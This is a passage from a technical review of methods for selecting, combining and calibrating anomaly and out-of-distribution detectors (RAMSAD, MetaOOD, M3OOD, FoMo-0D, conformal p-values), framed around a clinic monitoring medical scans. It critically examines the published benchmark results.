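$$\frac{\text{average distance of its retrieved segments}}{\text{share of the new segments that retrieved it}},$$

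where lower is better, so that one chance resemblance counts for less than many. Finally, it averages the performance of every detector over the six best-matching series and picks the highest. An optional step uses written descriptions of the past datasets to adjust the vectors.

The results are in VUS-PR, a relative of average precision that tolerates small errors in timing.

| Selector | Familiar fields | Unfamiliar fields |
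|---|---|---|
| RAMSAD | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| SATZilla, the best earlier selector | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Nearest series by dynamic time warping | 0.69 | 0.44 |

SATZilla is a trained selector that uses summary statistics of each series. Dynamic time warping compares two series directly after stretching them in time to line up. On familiar fields, this old, simple measure did as well as SATZilla, much as nearest-dataset selection almost matched MetaOD on related datasets. On unfamiliar fields, every learned selector lost accuracy, typically about 0.19. RAMSAD lost slightly less, and it beat SATZilla on these fields even with a tenth of its past series. The pretrained network seems to account for most of RAMSAD's accuracy, because its vectors reached 0.75 and 0.59 without the written descriptions.

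Labelled past data were still very useful. On familiar fields, the best selector that didn't use them relied on artificial anomalies and scored only 0.40. Panourgias and colleagues also asked a large language model, Mistral Large 3, to choose the detector. It scored between 0.28 and 0.42 when given features, pictures or written summaries of the series, and between 0.66 and 0.72 when they added five similar past series with every detector's performance on them. General knowledge about detectors was evidently much less useful than their past results on similar data.

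In *Retrieval Over Training*, too, the inventors of RAMSAD test their own method, so its lead needs independent confirmation. *RAMSeS* (2026) takes a different approach and adds separate robustness tests for the detectors.

The clinic can copy the unfamiliar-field test with its own labelled archives. It would hide one hospital's labels, let the selector choose a candidate using the other hospitals, and then use the hidden labels to measure the regret. Repeating this for every hospital, for both the selector and global best, would show whether the similarity measure improves the choice. All the archives from one hospital have to be hidden together, or the test will resemble the familiar-field test. Five hospitals give only five results, which is enough to reveal a selector that often fails badly but not to distinguish two selectors that differ by a few points of AUROC.

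## Does learned selection work for out-of-distribution detection?

The learned selectors described so far choose detectors for data tables and time series. Qin and colleagues' MetaOOD applies the same approach to images and to detectors that start from ID data only. It beat every other selection rule in their test. But the next-best rules probably chose Openmax for every task, and most of the possible gain over always choosing Openmax comes from a single ID dataset. This section gives AUROC in percent.

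### How MetaOOD predicts performance

MetaOOD compares datasets by what people have written about them. It works as follows:

1. Run 11 detectors on past pairs of one ID and one OOD dataset, and record each AUROC in the performance matrix.
2. Write a short description of every ID dataset, OOD dataset and detector. For CIFAR-10 it lists the ten kinds of object and the image size. The detector descriptions come from the documentation of a software library.
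3. Convert each description into a vector with a language model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together.
4. Train a regressor $f$ to predict the AUROC from three vectors, one each for the ID dataset, the OOD dataset and the detector.
5. For a new pair, compute the prediction for every detector and pick the highest:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_j f(e_{\text{ID}},e_{\text{OOD}},e_j).$$

The regressor is a set of boosted trees. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Each tree checks a few conditions, such as whether the third number in the OOD dataset's vector exceeds some value, and returns a stored number.

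The trees are worth using only if they learn how datasets and detectors interact. If they learned only that some datasets are easy and some detectors are good, the predicted score would be $f=g(e_{\text{ID}},e_{\text{OOD}})+h(e_j)$. Since $g$ is the same for all 11 detectors, the selector would always pick the detector with the highest $h$, just as global best does. To learn the interaction, the trees need past dataset pairs on which different detectors perform best.

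Selection takes a few seconds, but its speed matters little because fitting the chosen detector took only 22 to 83 seconds on the four pairs that Qin and colleagues timed. A clinic could run all 11 detectors in an afternoon and still not know which one to trust.

### Results on 24 pairs

Qin and colleagues compared MetaOOD with 11 other rules on 24 test pairs. For each pair, they ranked the 12 rules by the AUROC of the detector each one chose. The $p$-values come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests of MetaOOD against each of the other rules.

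| Selection rule | Average rank | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| MetaOOD | 3.17 | – |
| MetaOOD with meta-features instead of text | 4.38 | 0.036 |
| Global best | 4.48 | 0.018 |
| ALORS | 4.48 | 0.018 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.48 | 0.018 |
| Nearest dataset | 6.38 | 0.0004 |
| NCF | 7.02 | 0.0027 |
| ISAC | 7.13 | 0.0001 |
| Random detector | 7.92 | 0.0005 |
| Average of all 11 detectors' scores | 8.71 | <0.0001 |
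| Always maximum softmax probability | 9.04 | <0.0001 |
| Always ODIN | 10.83 | <0.0001 |

ALORS splits the performance matrix into factors, much as MetaOD does, and NCF replaces the product of the factors with a neural network. ODIN is a variant of maximum softmax probability that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image.

MetaOOD's $p$-values are lowest in comparisons with weak rules. A cautious threshold for 11 comparisons is $p < 0.05/11$, or about 0.0045, and the comparisons with the four closest rivals do not meet it. The test also treats the 24 pairs as independent, although they draw on at most four ID datasets.

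Text descriptions helped more than image statistics did. The version that used hand-made meta-features, such as colour, texture and the classifier's softmax probabilities, barely beat global best. Adding those features to the text gave about the same result as text alone. Rewording the descriptions made no significant difference, and vectors from two other language models worked nearly as well.

Nearest-dataset selection did worse than global best, as it had on the unrelated tables in MetaOD's test.

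None of the 11 methods compared with MetaOOD uses an internal measure, artificial outliers or the detectors' scores on an unlabelled deployment sample. The comparison therefore can't show whether a clinic would do better with MetaOOD or with a method that uses one of these.

### How much better than Openmax could any selector be?

Global best, ALORS and GPT-4o mini have identical average ranks and identical $p$-values, which suggests they made the same choices. Qin and colleagues say that GPT-4o mini consistently chose Openmax. Openmax also has the highest average on the six past pairs that use CIFAR-10 as ID data (91.9, against 90.4 for nearest neighbours), so global best would choose it based on those pairs. Always using Openmax is therefore the baseline that a learned selector needs to outperform.

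The full table of AUROCs shows by how much it can be beaten. The figures below are average regrets, calculated from that table, on the 15 test pairs that the paper's text specifies, which match each of three ID datasets with five large collections of OOD images. The ViM detector combines the logits with a measure of how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the directions in which normal images vary.

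| Rule | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openmax | 0.80 | 0.91 | 7.45 | 3.05 |
| ViM | 2.81 | 4.54 | 2.42 | 3.26 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 5.31 | 4.57 | 12.53 | 7.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.42 | 19.88 | 0.00 | 7.77 |
| Random detector | 5.49 | 7.93 | 11.43 | 8.29 |
| Mahalanobis for Fashion-MNIST, otherwise Openmax | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.57 |

Picking a detector at random loses more than 8 points, and always using Openmax avoids most of that loss. On the ten pairs with CIFAR-100 or ImageNet as ID data, Openmax is the best detector three times and never more than 2.86 points behind the best. A perfect selector would beat it by an average of 0.85 points on those pairs.

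On Fashion-MNIST, however, Openmax trails Mahalanobis on all five pairs, by 5.55 to 8.63 points, and these pairs account for 81% of its total regret. Another 12% comes from the two pairs that use photographs of surface textures as outliers for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the other eight pairs, Openmax is behind the best detector by 0.38 points on average and 0.91 at most.

On these data, the case for learned selection is mostly that someone monitoring a classifier of small greyscale clothing images should use Mahalanobis. This is useful to know, but it applies to only one ID dataset. The outliers were also photographs of animals, plants and household objects, which a check on image size and colour might well catch before any detector ran.

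Average ranks don't show how large the differences in AUROC are. In the published figures, tied rules each get the average of their places. Suppose MetaOOD picks the best detector, the three rules above all pick Openmax, and every other rule does worse. MetaOOD then gets rank 1, and the other three share places 2, 3 and 4, so each gets rank 3. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and a hard set of bird, aircraft and car pictures as outliers, this two-place lead would correspond to 0.30 points of AUROC. With Fashion-MNIST and a broad collection of everyday photographs, it would correspond to 8.63. MetaOOD's lead of 1.31 places in the published averages could therefore reflect almost any gain from trivial to useful.

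The 11 candidates were also less varied than they seem. One candidate, Monte Carlo dropout, averages several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. On ImageNet, its AUROC matches that of maximum softmax probability to two decimals on all 12 OOD sets, presumably because that network had no dropout.

### What had the selector already seen?

According to the paper's text, the past data pair CIFAR-10 with six older OOD sets, and the test data are the 15 pairs above. The other ID datasets "undergo a similar train test split", which brings the total to 24 test pairs, but the paper does not list them. The full table has 46 pairs, so if there was a single split, at most 22 were left to learn from.

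Six pairs would make the result hard to explain. With CIFAR-10 as the only past ID dataset, the vector for the ID description would never vary, so a decision tree couldn't split on it. The selector therefore couldn't learn that clothing pictures need a different detector from photographs, and most of the possible gain comes from that distinction.

The paper's appendix lists how often the trees split on each number in the vectors. The first number of the ID vector was used most, with 408 splits. Those trees must therefore have been trained on several ID datasets, which suggests that the selector was too.

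In the same counts, nearly all of the most used numbers are among the first few of each vector. Qin and colleagues take this to mean that the first few carry the most information, but the language model puts the positions in no particular order. A more likely explanation is that, with so few datasets, hundreds of positions separate them equally well, and the software breaks ties by choosing the earliest. The trees would then be using the vectors to tell past datasets apart, with little regard for what the descriptions mean, and where a new dataset ends up in the trees would be partly luck. The results were stable when the descriptions were reworded and when other language models were used. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive because it comes from the same few datasets.

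Two datasets in Qin and colleagues' test pairs also appear in their past data, although they say their split guarantees that none do. The texture photographs are in both the older and the newer group of OOD sets, with the same citation. The results list them as "Texture" and "Textures", and with CIFAR-10 as ID data, every detector's scores on the two differ by 0.15 points or less. CIFAR-100 is in the older group of OOD sets and is also an ID dataset in the tests.

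The overlap probably helped. In the past data, Mahalanobis beat Openmax on the texture photographs by 96.78 to 92.71. A selector that has learned this will pick Mahalanobis for the texture pairs in the test. Mahalanobis beats Openmax on all of those pairs, though by only 0.13 points with ImageNet. Qin and colleagues cite the closeness of the vectors for "Texture" and "Textures" as a sign that their language model captures similarity well, but vectors for two descriptions of the same dataset should be close anyway.

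More past data would address several of these objections. *OOD-Chameleon*, which selects training algorithms instead of detectors, learns from a collection of datasets built to represent many kinds of shift. A clinic could build a similar collection for detectors by altering its archived data in many known ways, but it would then have to rely on artificial outliers.

### Describing outliers in advance

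The text version of MetaOOD receives a separate description of the OOD dataset, which is more informative than an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images. Whoever writes that description has to know what the outliers are.

The clinic knows this only in part. It could describe CT scans, heart scans and scans from the new machine, get the selector's predictions for each, and pick the detector with the best predicted average or worst-case performance. This would be a sensible use of such a selector, and the descriptions would state the clinic's assumption about its outliers in plain words. It would not help the clinic choose a detector for a software fault that nobody has anticipated.

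In this benchmark, the OOD description hardly matters. The rule in the last row of the regret table uses only the identity of the ID dataset, and its average regret is 0.57 points, so knowing the OOD dataset as well could recover at most that much. ID data alone cannot rank detectors in general, so this result reflects the particular outliers in the test. All five OOD collections consist of photographs from public sources, and they tend to favour the same detector for a given ID dataset. The rule was also chosen with knowledge of the results.

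The descriptions leave out the classifier. Two hospitals that train different networks on the same scans would get the same recommendation, even though the detectors use the networks' logits and features. The nearest-neighbour detector scores very differently on ImageNet in two benchmarks, which suggests that the network and the implementation can matter more than anything in the descriptions.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge several limits of MetaOOD. It may fail when good past pairs are scarce or unlike the new one. It also handles only one kind of data at a time, recommends a single detector instead of a short list, and cannot abstain when uncertain.

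This last gap matters most for a monitor. Every path through a decision tree ends at a stored number, so a regressor trained on photographs will return 11 predicted AUROCs for a description of brain scans, and they will look just like its predictions for more photographs. Until someone adds a proper measure of uncertainty, a clinic could check how close its descriptions are to the nearest past ones and use a fixed detector when they are far away. It would have to choose the distance cut-off by withholding some of its own labelled archives from the selector.

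### Selecting detectors for video

*M3OOD* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to video, where a system can check both the frames and the motion between them. The study used nine candidate detectors and 12 ID-OOD pairs drawn from five collections of action videos. In four pairs, the ID and OOD videos show different actions from the same collection, and in the other eight, the OOD videos come from another collection.

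M3OOD uses the videos themselves instead of written descriptions. A pretrained video network turns the frames and a map of each pixel's motion into vectors. The selector combines these vectors with meta-features such as colourfulness, edge density and motion direction. Boosted trees again predict each detector's AUROC. Leaving out either the vectors or the meta-features made the selections worse.

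The selector doesn't need a written description of the outliers, but it does need a sample of videos that includes some. If it averages the vectors over an unlabelled sample in which 5% of the videos are outliers, the average moves only one-twentieth of the way from the normal videos towards the outliers. A slight change in the normal videos could easily move the average further. The clinic would face the same difficulty as with any other use of deployment data.

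M3OOD had the best average rank of 11 rules. It was significantly better than global best ($p=0.031$), random choice ($p=0.003$) and GPT-4o mini ($p=0.0015$), but not significantly better than nearest-dataset selection ($p=0.06$) or ALORS ($p=0.125$). Twelve pairs are too few to settle these comparisons, especially because the test drops any pair on which both rules choose the same detector. If only four pairs remain, the two-sided $p$-value cannot be lower than 0.125, even if one rule does better on all four.

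The room for improvement was again small. On the paper's published AUROCs and splits, global best picks ViM in two splits and nearest neighbours in the third. Its average regret is 1.95 points, against 5.1 for a random detector, so a perfect selector would have beaten global best by just under two points on average. A bad choice could lose far more. When the ID and OOD videos showed different actions from the Kinetics collection, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 35.83, well below chance, while the best detectors reached 76.16.

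M3OOD shares most of MetaOOD's other weaknesses. Each split offers only seven or ten past pairs. Three of the collections serve as OOD data in both the past and the test pairs of the same split, so a selector tested with kitchen videos as outliers for one ID dataset may already have been trained on every detector's results with them as outliers for another. It also has no "I do not know" output, though M3OOD lists adding one as future work.

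### Asking a language model to choose

A large language model could recommend a detector from general knowledge, without the performance matrix. In the MetaOOD tests, Qin and colleagues gave descriptions of the datasets and detectors to GPT-4o mini and asked it to name the detector with the highest AUROC for each of the 24 pairs. It consistently named Openmax.

Qin and colleagues see this as promising because the model found the best overall detector with no prior knowledge of how the detectors perform. However, the model gave the same answer to every question, which was a good default here but doesn't show that it can match detectors to tasks. It may also have had prior knowledge, since the datasets and detectors are all public and years of papers reporting their scores were available as training text.

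But remembering those scores wouldn't obviously lead to choosing Openmax. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, nearest neighbours did slightly better than Openmax on ImageNet's far group. The wording of the prompt may have mattered more. The description of Openmax is fairly detailed and ends with the detector using the activation of an "unknown class" as its score, which sounds just like the task. One could test this by shuffling the descriptions, hiding the names or rewriting every description in the same style.

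GPT-4o mini did poorly on video. Qin and colleagues suggest that it failed to capture how the different kinds of input interact, but the prompt was also weak, and a person given the same information would have struggled too. The published prompt refers to 24 pairs when there were 12, and its dataset descriptions omit HMDB51, which was used in six of the 12. It identifies ViM, the best detector on half of the pairs, only by its name and the title of its paper.

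In *PyOD 2*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024) added a language-model selector to PyOD, a widely used library for outlier detection. They tested it with ten candidate detectors on 17 public datasets. Its choices had an average rank of 2.41, compared with 2.65 for always using an autoencoder. The difference adds up to about four places over the 17 datasets, which a single lucky pick could produce. They report no significance test and did not check whether the model's training data included results for these datasets, which belong to a popular benchmark.

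GPT-4o mini was small even for 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do. In Panourgias and colleagues' 2026 study, Mistral Large 3 chose well only when it could see past results on similar series. This suggests using a language model to read a performance matrix, not to replace one. Stronger models may also remember more published results, which would make their scores on public benchmarks harder to interpret.

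Software is already moving from single recommendations to agents. Version 3 of PyOD comes with optional instructions for the coding agent Claude Code, and with a server that lets other language models operate the library. An agent can fit the candidates, examine their scores and make artificial outliers, so it could carry out most of the methods in the preceding sections. It would still need to assume something about the outliers, as a person would.

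Private data would be a fairer test because archives that never left the hospital cannot have been in a language model's training text. The clinic already has the labels to score the model's answers. It could test the model with the same hide-one-hospital method as any learned selector, with and without the other hospitals' results in the prompt.

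## Is it better to combine detectors than to choose one?

Every method so far picks one candidate detector. The clinic could instead combine the outputs of several, or use a general detector that others have already trained on a huge range of datasets. In this section, AUROC is in percent, while average precision (AP) still runs from 0 to 1.

### Averaging every candidate

Averaging the detectors' raw scores fails because the scores have different scales. Suppose LOF gives the clinic's scans values between 1 and 2, and the Mahalanobis detector gives squared distances between 200 and 900. Their average ranks the scans almost exactly as the Mahalanobis detector alone does.

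The remedy is to compare each score with the same detector's scores on held-out normal scans. The clinic can subtract the mean of those normal scores and divide by their standard deviation, but a detector that occasionally produces enormous scores may then dominate the average. The clinic can instead replace each score with its rank among the normal scores. This prevents any detector from dominating, but every scan that scores beyond the most extreme normal scan gets the same rank.

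On a common scale, averaging helps if the detectors are all fairly good and make different mistakes. Suppose each detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, for normal scans and outliers alike, and the outliers lie $d$ higher on average. If there are $m$ detectors, the mean of their $d$ values is $\bar d$, and their errors have correlation $r$, the averaged score has

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{2\,(1+(m-1)r)/m}}\right).$$

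| Detectors in the average | AUROC of the best one | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Four equally good, independent errors | 76 | 92 |
| Four equally good, errors correlated at 0.8 | 76 | 78 |
| One good and nine useless, independent errors | 92 | 67 |

Zhao and colleagues averaged all 302 of their candidate detectors. On related datasets, this ensemble reached an AP of 0.138, against 0.154 for isolation forest and 0.204 for their learned selector, MetaOD. The ensemble had the worst average rank of all the methods they compared. They attribute this to some candidates doing badly on any given dataset, which lowers the average.

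Qin and colleagues give the same explanation for why averaging the scores of their 11 OOD detectors did worse than picking one detector at random. Differences in scale may also have contributed. Neither paper's main text mentions rescaling the scores, and Qin and colleagues' pool mixes squared distances with energies and probabilities.

### Averaging a few good ones

A selective ensemble averages only the candidates that seem useful. Both teams suggest that this might work better, and Zhao and colleagues cite a 2016 method by Shebuti Rayana and Leman Akoglu. Neither team tested the idea, and both object to the amount of computation needed to run so many detectors.

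Choosing which detectors to combine without labels is still a selection problem, but a bad choice does less harm. In the bell-curve model, averaging five independent detectors that each have an AUROC of 76 gives 94. If one of the five is useless, the average still reaches 90, whereas picking the useless one alone would give 50. The danger is that the detectors make the same mistakes, because a rule that picks them by consensus will favour poor candidates that agree with one another.

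Most of the evidence comes from ensembles whose designers fixed the members in advance. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on 2,446 tables, training them on normal rows only. It averaged each conventional detector's results over several settings, which shows what to expect without tuning. EGMM, an ensemble of Gaussian mixture models, had the second-best average rank by AP (4.88), well ahead of LOF (6.20) and nearest neighbours (6.68).

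Isolation forest is also an ensemble, but it came twelfth (9.56). Both ensembles were less sensitive to their settings than most detectors, so averaging reduces the need for tuning, but it doesn't make a poorly suited detector good. Isolation forest is a respectable default for a contaminated archive, but this result suggests it is a weaker one when the training data are clean.

### Raising an alarm when any detector does

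The clinic could also flag a scan whenever at least one detector does. Detector C in the earlier example worked this way, and its weakness is that false alarms add up. When $m$ detectors make independent errors and each has a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the combined rate is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m.$$

If a scan is flagged whenever any of 11 detectors flags it, false alarms add up. When each detector has a 1% false alarm rate and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 10.5%, so 1,000 normal scans would produce about 105 false alarms instead of 10. The combined rate would stay at 1% if all 11 detectors flagged the same normal scans, and it would reach 11% if their false alarms never overlapped.

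We can correct for this using p-values. A scan's p-value under a detector is the share of normal scans that score at least as high, so a small value means an unusual scan, whatever the detector's scale. For a new normal scan, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, raises an alarm only if at least one of the $m$ p-values is at most $\alpha/m$. This keeps the combined false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ however the detectors' errors are related.

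The correction lowers sensitivity. With 11 detectors and a 1% target, each one has to work at a false alarm rate of 0.09%. If only one detector responds to a certain kind of outlier and scores it two standard deviations above normal scans on average, its detection rate falls from 37% to 13%. For outliers five standard deviations above, the rate falls only from 99.6% to 97%, so the correction mainly reduces the clinic's detection of subtle outliers.

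### Choosing networks afresh for each scan

Xue, He and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Power of OOD Detection via Sample-Aware Model Selection* (2024), use a less severe correction, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. Their candidates are several pretrained networks that all use the same kind of score, such as nearest-neighbour distance. For each input, the method works as follows:

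1. Compute the input's p-value under each of the $m$ networks.
2. Sort the p-values so that $p_{(1)}\le p_{(2)}\le\dots\le p_{(m)}$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)}\le k\alpha/m$.
4. If there is one, flag the input and list the $k$ networks with the smallest p-values as the ones that recognised it. Otherwise, accept the input.

With five networks and $\alpha=5\%$, the limits are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. An input with p-values of 1.5%, 1.8%, 20%, 50% and 70% passes Bonferroni's test, because the smallest exceeds 1%. Xue and colleagues' method flags it because the second smallest is below 2%, although neither of the two low p-values would be enough on its own.

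They prove that the method accepts a normal input with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the networks' scores on it are independent. Independence is unlikely in practice, since an unusual but healthy brain will probably get abnormal scores from several networks at once. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the guarantee still holds under common forms of positive correlation. In the worst case, though, the false alarm rate can reach $\alpha$ multiplied by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, which is 2.45 for six networks. With seven networks and CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the measured false alarm rates were between 4.93% and 5.04%, against a target of 5%.

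The detection claim is weaker. Suppose a fixed share $\pi$ of the networks recognise an outlier, and let $g(0)$ be the density of their p-values near zero. As the number of networks grows, the probability of flagging the outlier approaches 1 if

$$(1-\pi)+\pi g(0)>\frac1\alpha.$$

The left side is the density of all the p-values near zero, where the p-values from networks that do not recognise the outlier have a density of 1. With $\alpha=5\%$, the left side must exceed 20. If a fifth of the networks recognise the outlier and their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and some limit, that limit must be below about 1%, so p-values just under 5% would not be enough.

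The condition also requires a fixed share of the networks to detect the outlier, so it doesn't help when only one does. That network's p-value generally has to be at most $\alpha/m$, and each network added to the pool lowers this threshold.

Xue and colleagues compared several ways of combining six networks, with nearest-neighbour scores, ImageNet as the ID data and four OOD collections.

| Rule | False alarm rate (%) | OOD images missed (%) | AUROC |
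|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 5.0 | 27.0 | 93.1 |
| Any alarm, uncorrected | 14.2 | 10.4 | 94.5 |
| Average p-value | 1.9 | 44.4 | 93.9 |
| At least 60% of networks agree | 4.6 | 29.8 | 94.0 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli correction | 1.8 | 42.2 | 94.2 |
| Xue and colleagues' method | 5.3 | 24.1 | 94.6 |

If six networks each raised false alarms on 5% of normal images, and their errors were independent, at least one network would flag 26.5% of those images. The uncorrected rule flagged 14.2%, so the networks' errors overlap more than independent errors would.

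All five ways of combining the networks had a higher AUROC than the best single network, and their AUROCs were within 0.7 points of one another. Most of the differences in how many images they missed therefore come from their different false alarm rates. A clinic that averaged the p-values and used normal scans to set a threshold for the average might get much of the same benefit. The simple average works here, unlike in the tests with 302 and 11 candidates, probably because all six networks are strong.

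The best single network missed fewer images than the combination on two collections of scenes (30% against 42%, and 38% against 49%), but far more on surface textures (36% against 3%). Nobody could have identified that network without outliers, and one of the six picked at random would miss 37% on average over the four collections. The combination therefore mainly protects against a bad pick.

The ImageNet results are somewhat better than the clinic could expect. For five of the six networks, Xue and colleagues chose the number of neighbours that minimised the share of OOD images missed, which the clinic could not do. With CIFAR-10 they fixed the number at 50, and combining networks helped more. The best single network missed 11.0% of OOD images, and the combination missed 3.8%.

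Combining networks removed the need to choose one, but someone still had to choose the score, and that choice mattered at least as much. The same procedure missed 37.1% of outliers with maximum softmax probability, 25.2% with energy and 21.6% with the Mahalanobis distance.

### One detector trained on artificial datasets

Shen, Wen and Akoglu (2024), in *FoMo-0D*, propose a detector that needs no selection or tuning. It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it takes a table of normal rows together with a new row. In a single pass it outputs the probability that the new row is an outlier. They trained it on 1.6 million artificial tables, most of them linear transformations of others, and made the tables like this:

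1. Draw a random mixture of up to five Gaussian clusters in up to 100 columns.
2. Sample normal rows from the region that holds the most typical 90% of the mixture.
3. Pick some columns at random, multiply the variance in them by five, sample again, and keep the rows outside that region as outliers.
4. Give the network some of the normal rows, and train it to tell the remaining ones from the outliers.

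This recipe is the detector's prior, its built-in assumption about what data look like. If $\phi$ is one possible mixture and $D$ the user's normal rows, the network learns to approximate

$$p(y\mid x,D)\propto\int p(y\mid x,\phi)\,p(D\mid\phi)\,p(\phi)\,d\phi,$$

where $y$ is the label of the new row $x$. The user's data appear only in the middle term, which measures how well a mixture explains them. The first term, the chance that $x$ is an outlier under a given mixture, was settled when Shen and colleagues wrote step 3. The assumption about outliers has moved from the clinic's selection rule into the training data, where the clinic is less likely to notice it.

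Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) show how much it matters in *From Zero to Hero*. They trained the same network on other kinds of artificial table. Two of these kinds draw their normal rows from the same family of distributions and differ only in their outliers. In one, the outliers have extreme values in some columns. In the other, they break the relationships between columns, as Dai and Fan's generated rows do. The table gives AUROC on new artificial data.

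| Detector | Tested on extreme values | Tested on broken relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on extreme values | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Trained on broken relationships | 81.3 | 99.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.0 | 84.9 |

The network trained on broken relationships was worse at detecting extreme values than plain nearest neighbours, which had no pretraining. With another family of normal data, swapping the two kinds of outlier changed AUROC by less than 2 points, so a wrong prior does not always reduce performance much.

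Ding and colleagues gave their detector, OutFormer, a broader prior by training it on five kinds of outlier. Simply mixing the five lowered AUROC on real data from 92.0 to 89.8, but concentrating training on the kinds of table where the network was confidently right about some rows and confidently wrong about others raised it to 92.6. OutFormer also averages 50 passes over random subsets of rows and columns, which improved it significantly. *FoMo X* (2026) adds explainability signals to detectors of this kind.

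### Do pretrained detectors beat tuned ones?

Shen and colleagues compared FoMo-0D with 26 detectors on 57 real datasets, using the settings that each detector's inventors recommended. FoMo-0D was significantly worse than the best of them, DTE-NP ($p=0.016$), but not significantly worse than nearest neighbours ($p=0.106$). *MacrOData* shows that DTE-NP, despite its elaborate derivation, gives exactly the same ranking as the average squared distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours. The two strongest of the 26 detectors were therefore both versions of the old nearest-neighbour method, with $k=5$.

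Even this result may overstate how well FoMo-0D performs. According to the same analysis, the outliers in those 57 datasets mostly resemble Gaussian noise spread over many columns, which is close to the data FoMo-0D was trained on. Nearest-neighbour methods also suit such outliers.

OutFormer did better, with the best average rank on the 57 datasets. Its lead over nearest neighbours was not significant by AUROC ($p=0.06$), contrary to the paper's text. On more than 1,500 real datasets, it tied with DTE-NP by AUROC and significantly beat every other detector by AP, which gives more weight to the top-ranked inputs, the ones that trigger a monitor's alarms.

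OutFormer also came first in the *MacrOData* comparison, just ahead of EGMM. But 800 of the 2,446 tables are artificial and come from the same families as OutFormer's training data, and the OutFormer and *MacrOData* papers share several authors, so an independent test would be more convincing.

For images the evidence is poor. Shen and colleagues tested FoMo-0D on features from an image classifier, with ImageNet as the ID data and five OOD collections. Its AUROC averaged 52.1 and was 38.9 on wildlife photographs. They call this strong performance because it beat nearest neighbours, but nearest neighbours scored 49.1, slightly worse than chance. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, nearest neighbours exceeded 90 on similar data, so the way the features were prepared may have lowered every detector's score in Shen and colleagues' test. These results give a clinic with brain scans no reason to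 rely on FoMo-0D.

### Matching the method to the budget and the risk

Selecting a detector requires running many candidates once, but a combination has to run all its detectors on every scan. This adds little computation if they all reuse the logits and features of the clinic's classifier, and much more if each needs its own network, as in Xue and colleagues' method. Speed is a weak argument for a pretrained detector, even though it needs only one pass and no fitting. On the largest of the 57 datasets, FoMo-0D took 7.7 milliseconds per row, while nearest neighbours took 0.17 milliseconds after 1.4 seconds of preparation.

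Five or ten detectors with good records on similar data are worth combining, especially if they use different information. With 300 untested candidates, the poor ones make the average less reliable and the p-value limits become impractical. At a 5% target, one detector would need a p-value of 0.017% to raise an alarm on its own, but p-values computed from 1,000 held-out normal scans come only in steps of 0.1%. The clinic should shorten such a list first, using a learned selector if it has labelled archives from similar hospitals.

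The uncorrected any-alarm rule misses fewer outliers than Xue and colleagues' method but raises more false alarms, so it looks attractive if missed outliers are very harmful. If the ImageNet results applied to 10,000 scans, 500 of them outliers, the any-alarm rule would miss about 52 outliers and Xue and colleagues' method about 121. The any-alarm rule would also raise about 850 more false alarms, or 12 for each extra outlier caught. If only 100 of the scans were outliers, it would raise about 65 more false alarms for each extra outlier caught.

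A clinic that will accept more false alarms to catch more outliers can do so without the any-alarm rule. The two methods have nearly the same AUROC, so lowering the corrected method's threshold should catch about as many outliers for a similar number of false alarms. The harm from a missed outlier is therefore mainly a reason to change the threshold. Adding a detector is worthwhile when it catches outliers that the others miss at any threshold with a tolerable number of false alarms. An example is adding a check on image size and contrast to detectors that all use the same classifier's features.

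## What can the selection guarantee for a safety-critical monitor?

A clinic can guarantee how often its chosen detector will flag normal scans if it has kept some normal scans that were not used to choose the detector. To guarantee how many outliers the detector will catch, the clinic needs real outliers or an assumption about them. This section reports AUROC in percent.

### Calibrating the false alarm rate

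Conformal calibration finds a threshold with a known false alarm rate for any detector. Suppose the target is 1% and the clinic has 999 held-out normal scans. It scores them, sorts the scores from low to high, and flags any new scan that scores above the 990th. If a new scan is normal and comes from the same distribution as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places lie above the 990th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%. This rate holds even if the detector is poor, and ties between scores only make false alarms rarer.

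Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the rule as a p-value that counts the new scan together with the $n$ held-out scans $x_i$:

$$p(x)=\frac{1+|\{i:S(x_i)\ge S(x)\}|}{n+1},$$

and the monitor flags $x$ when $p(x)\le0.01$.

The 1% is an average over the sets of 999 scans that the clinic might have drawn, but the clinic has only one set. If many clinics followed this recipe, about 46% of them would have a true false alarm rate above 1%, and 5% would have a rate above about 1.6%. A clinic that wants more certainty can use the 995th score instead. Its expected false alarm rate is then 0.5%, and the true rate has about a 97% chance of being below 1%.

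That calculation covers one threshold fixed in advance. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that the ordinary guarantee no longer holds if the clinic changes its target after looking at the results. Bates and colleagues provide a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, so the clinic can choose among them afterwards, but the monitor then detects somewhat less.

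Using one calibration set for every new scan also links their p-values. If the 999 calibration scans happen to have low scores, all later scans look slightly too unusual. This matters if the clinic combines a month's p-values to test whether the whole month looks normal. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a standard way of combining p-values, then raises too many false alarms unless its cut-off is adjusted. With three times as many new scans as calibration scans, the unadjusted test raises a false alarm for about 20% of normal batches instead of the intended 5%.

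### Why the calibration scans must be fresh

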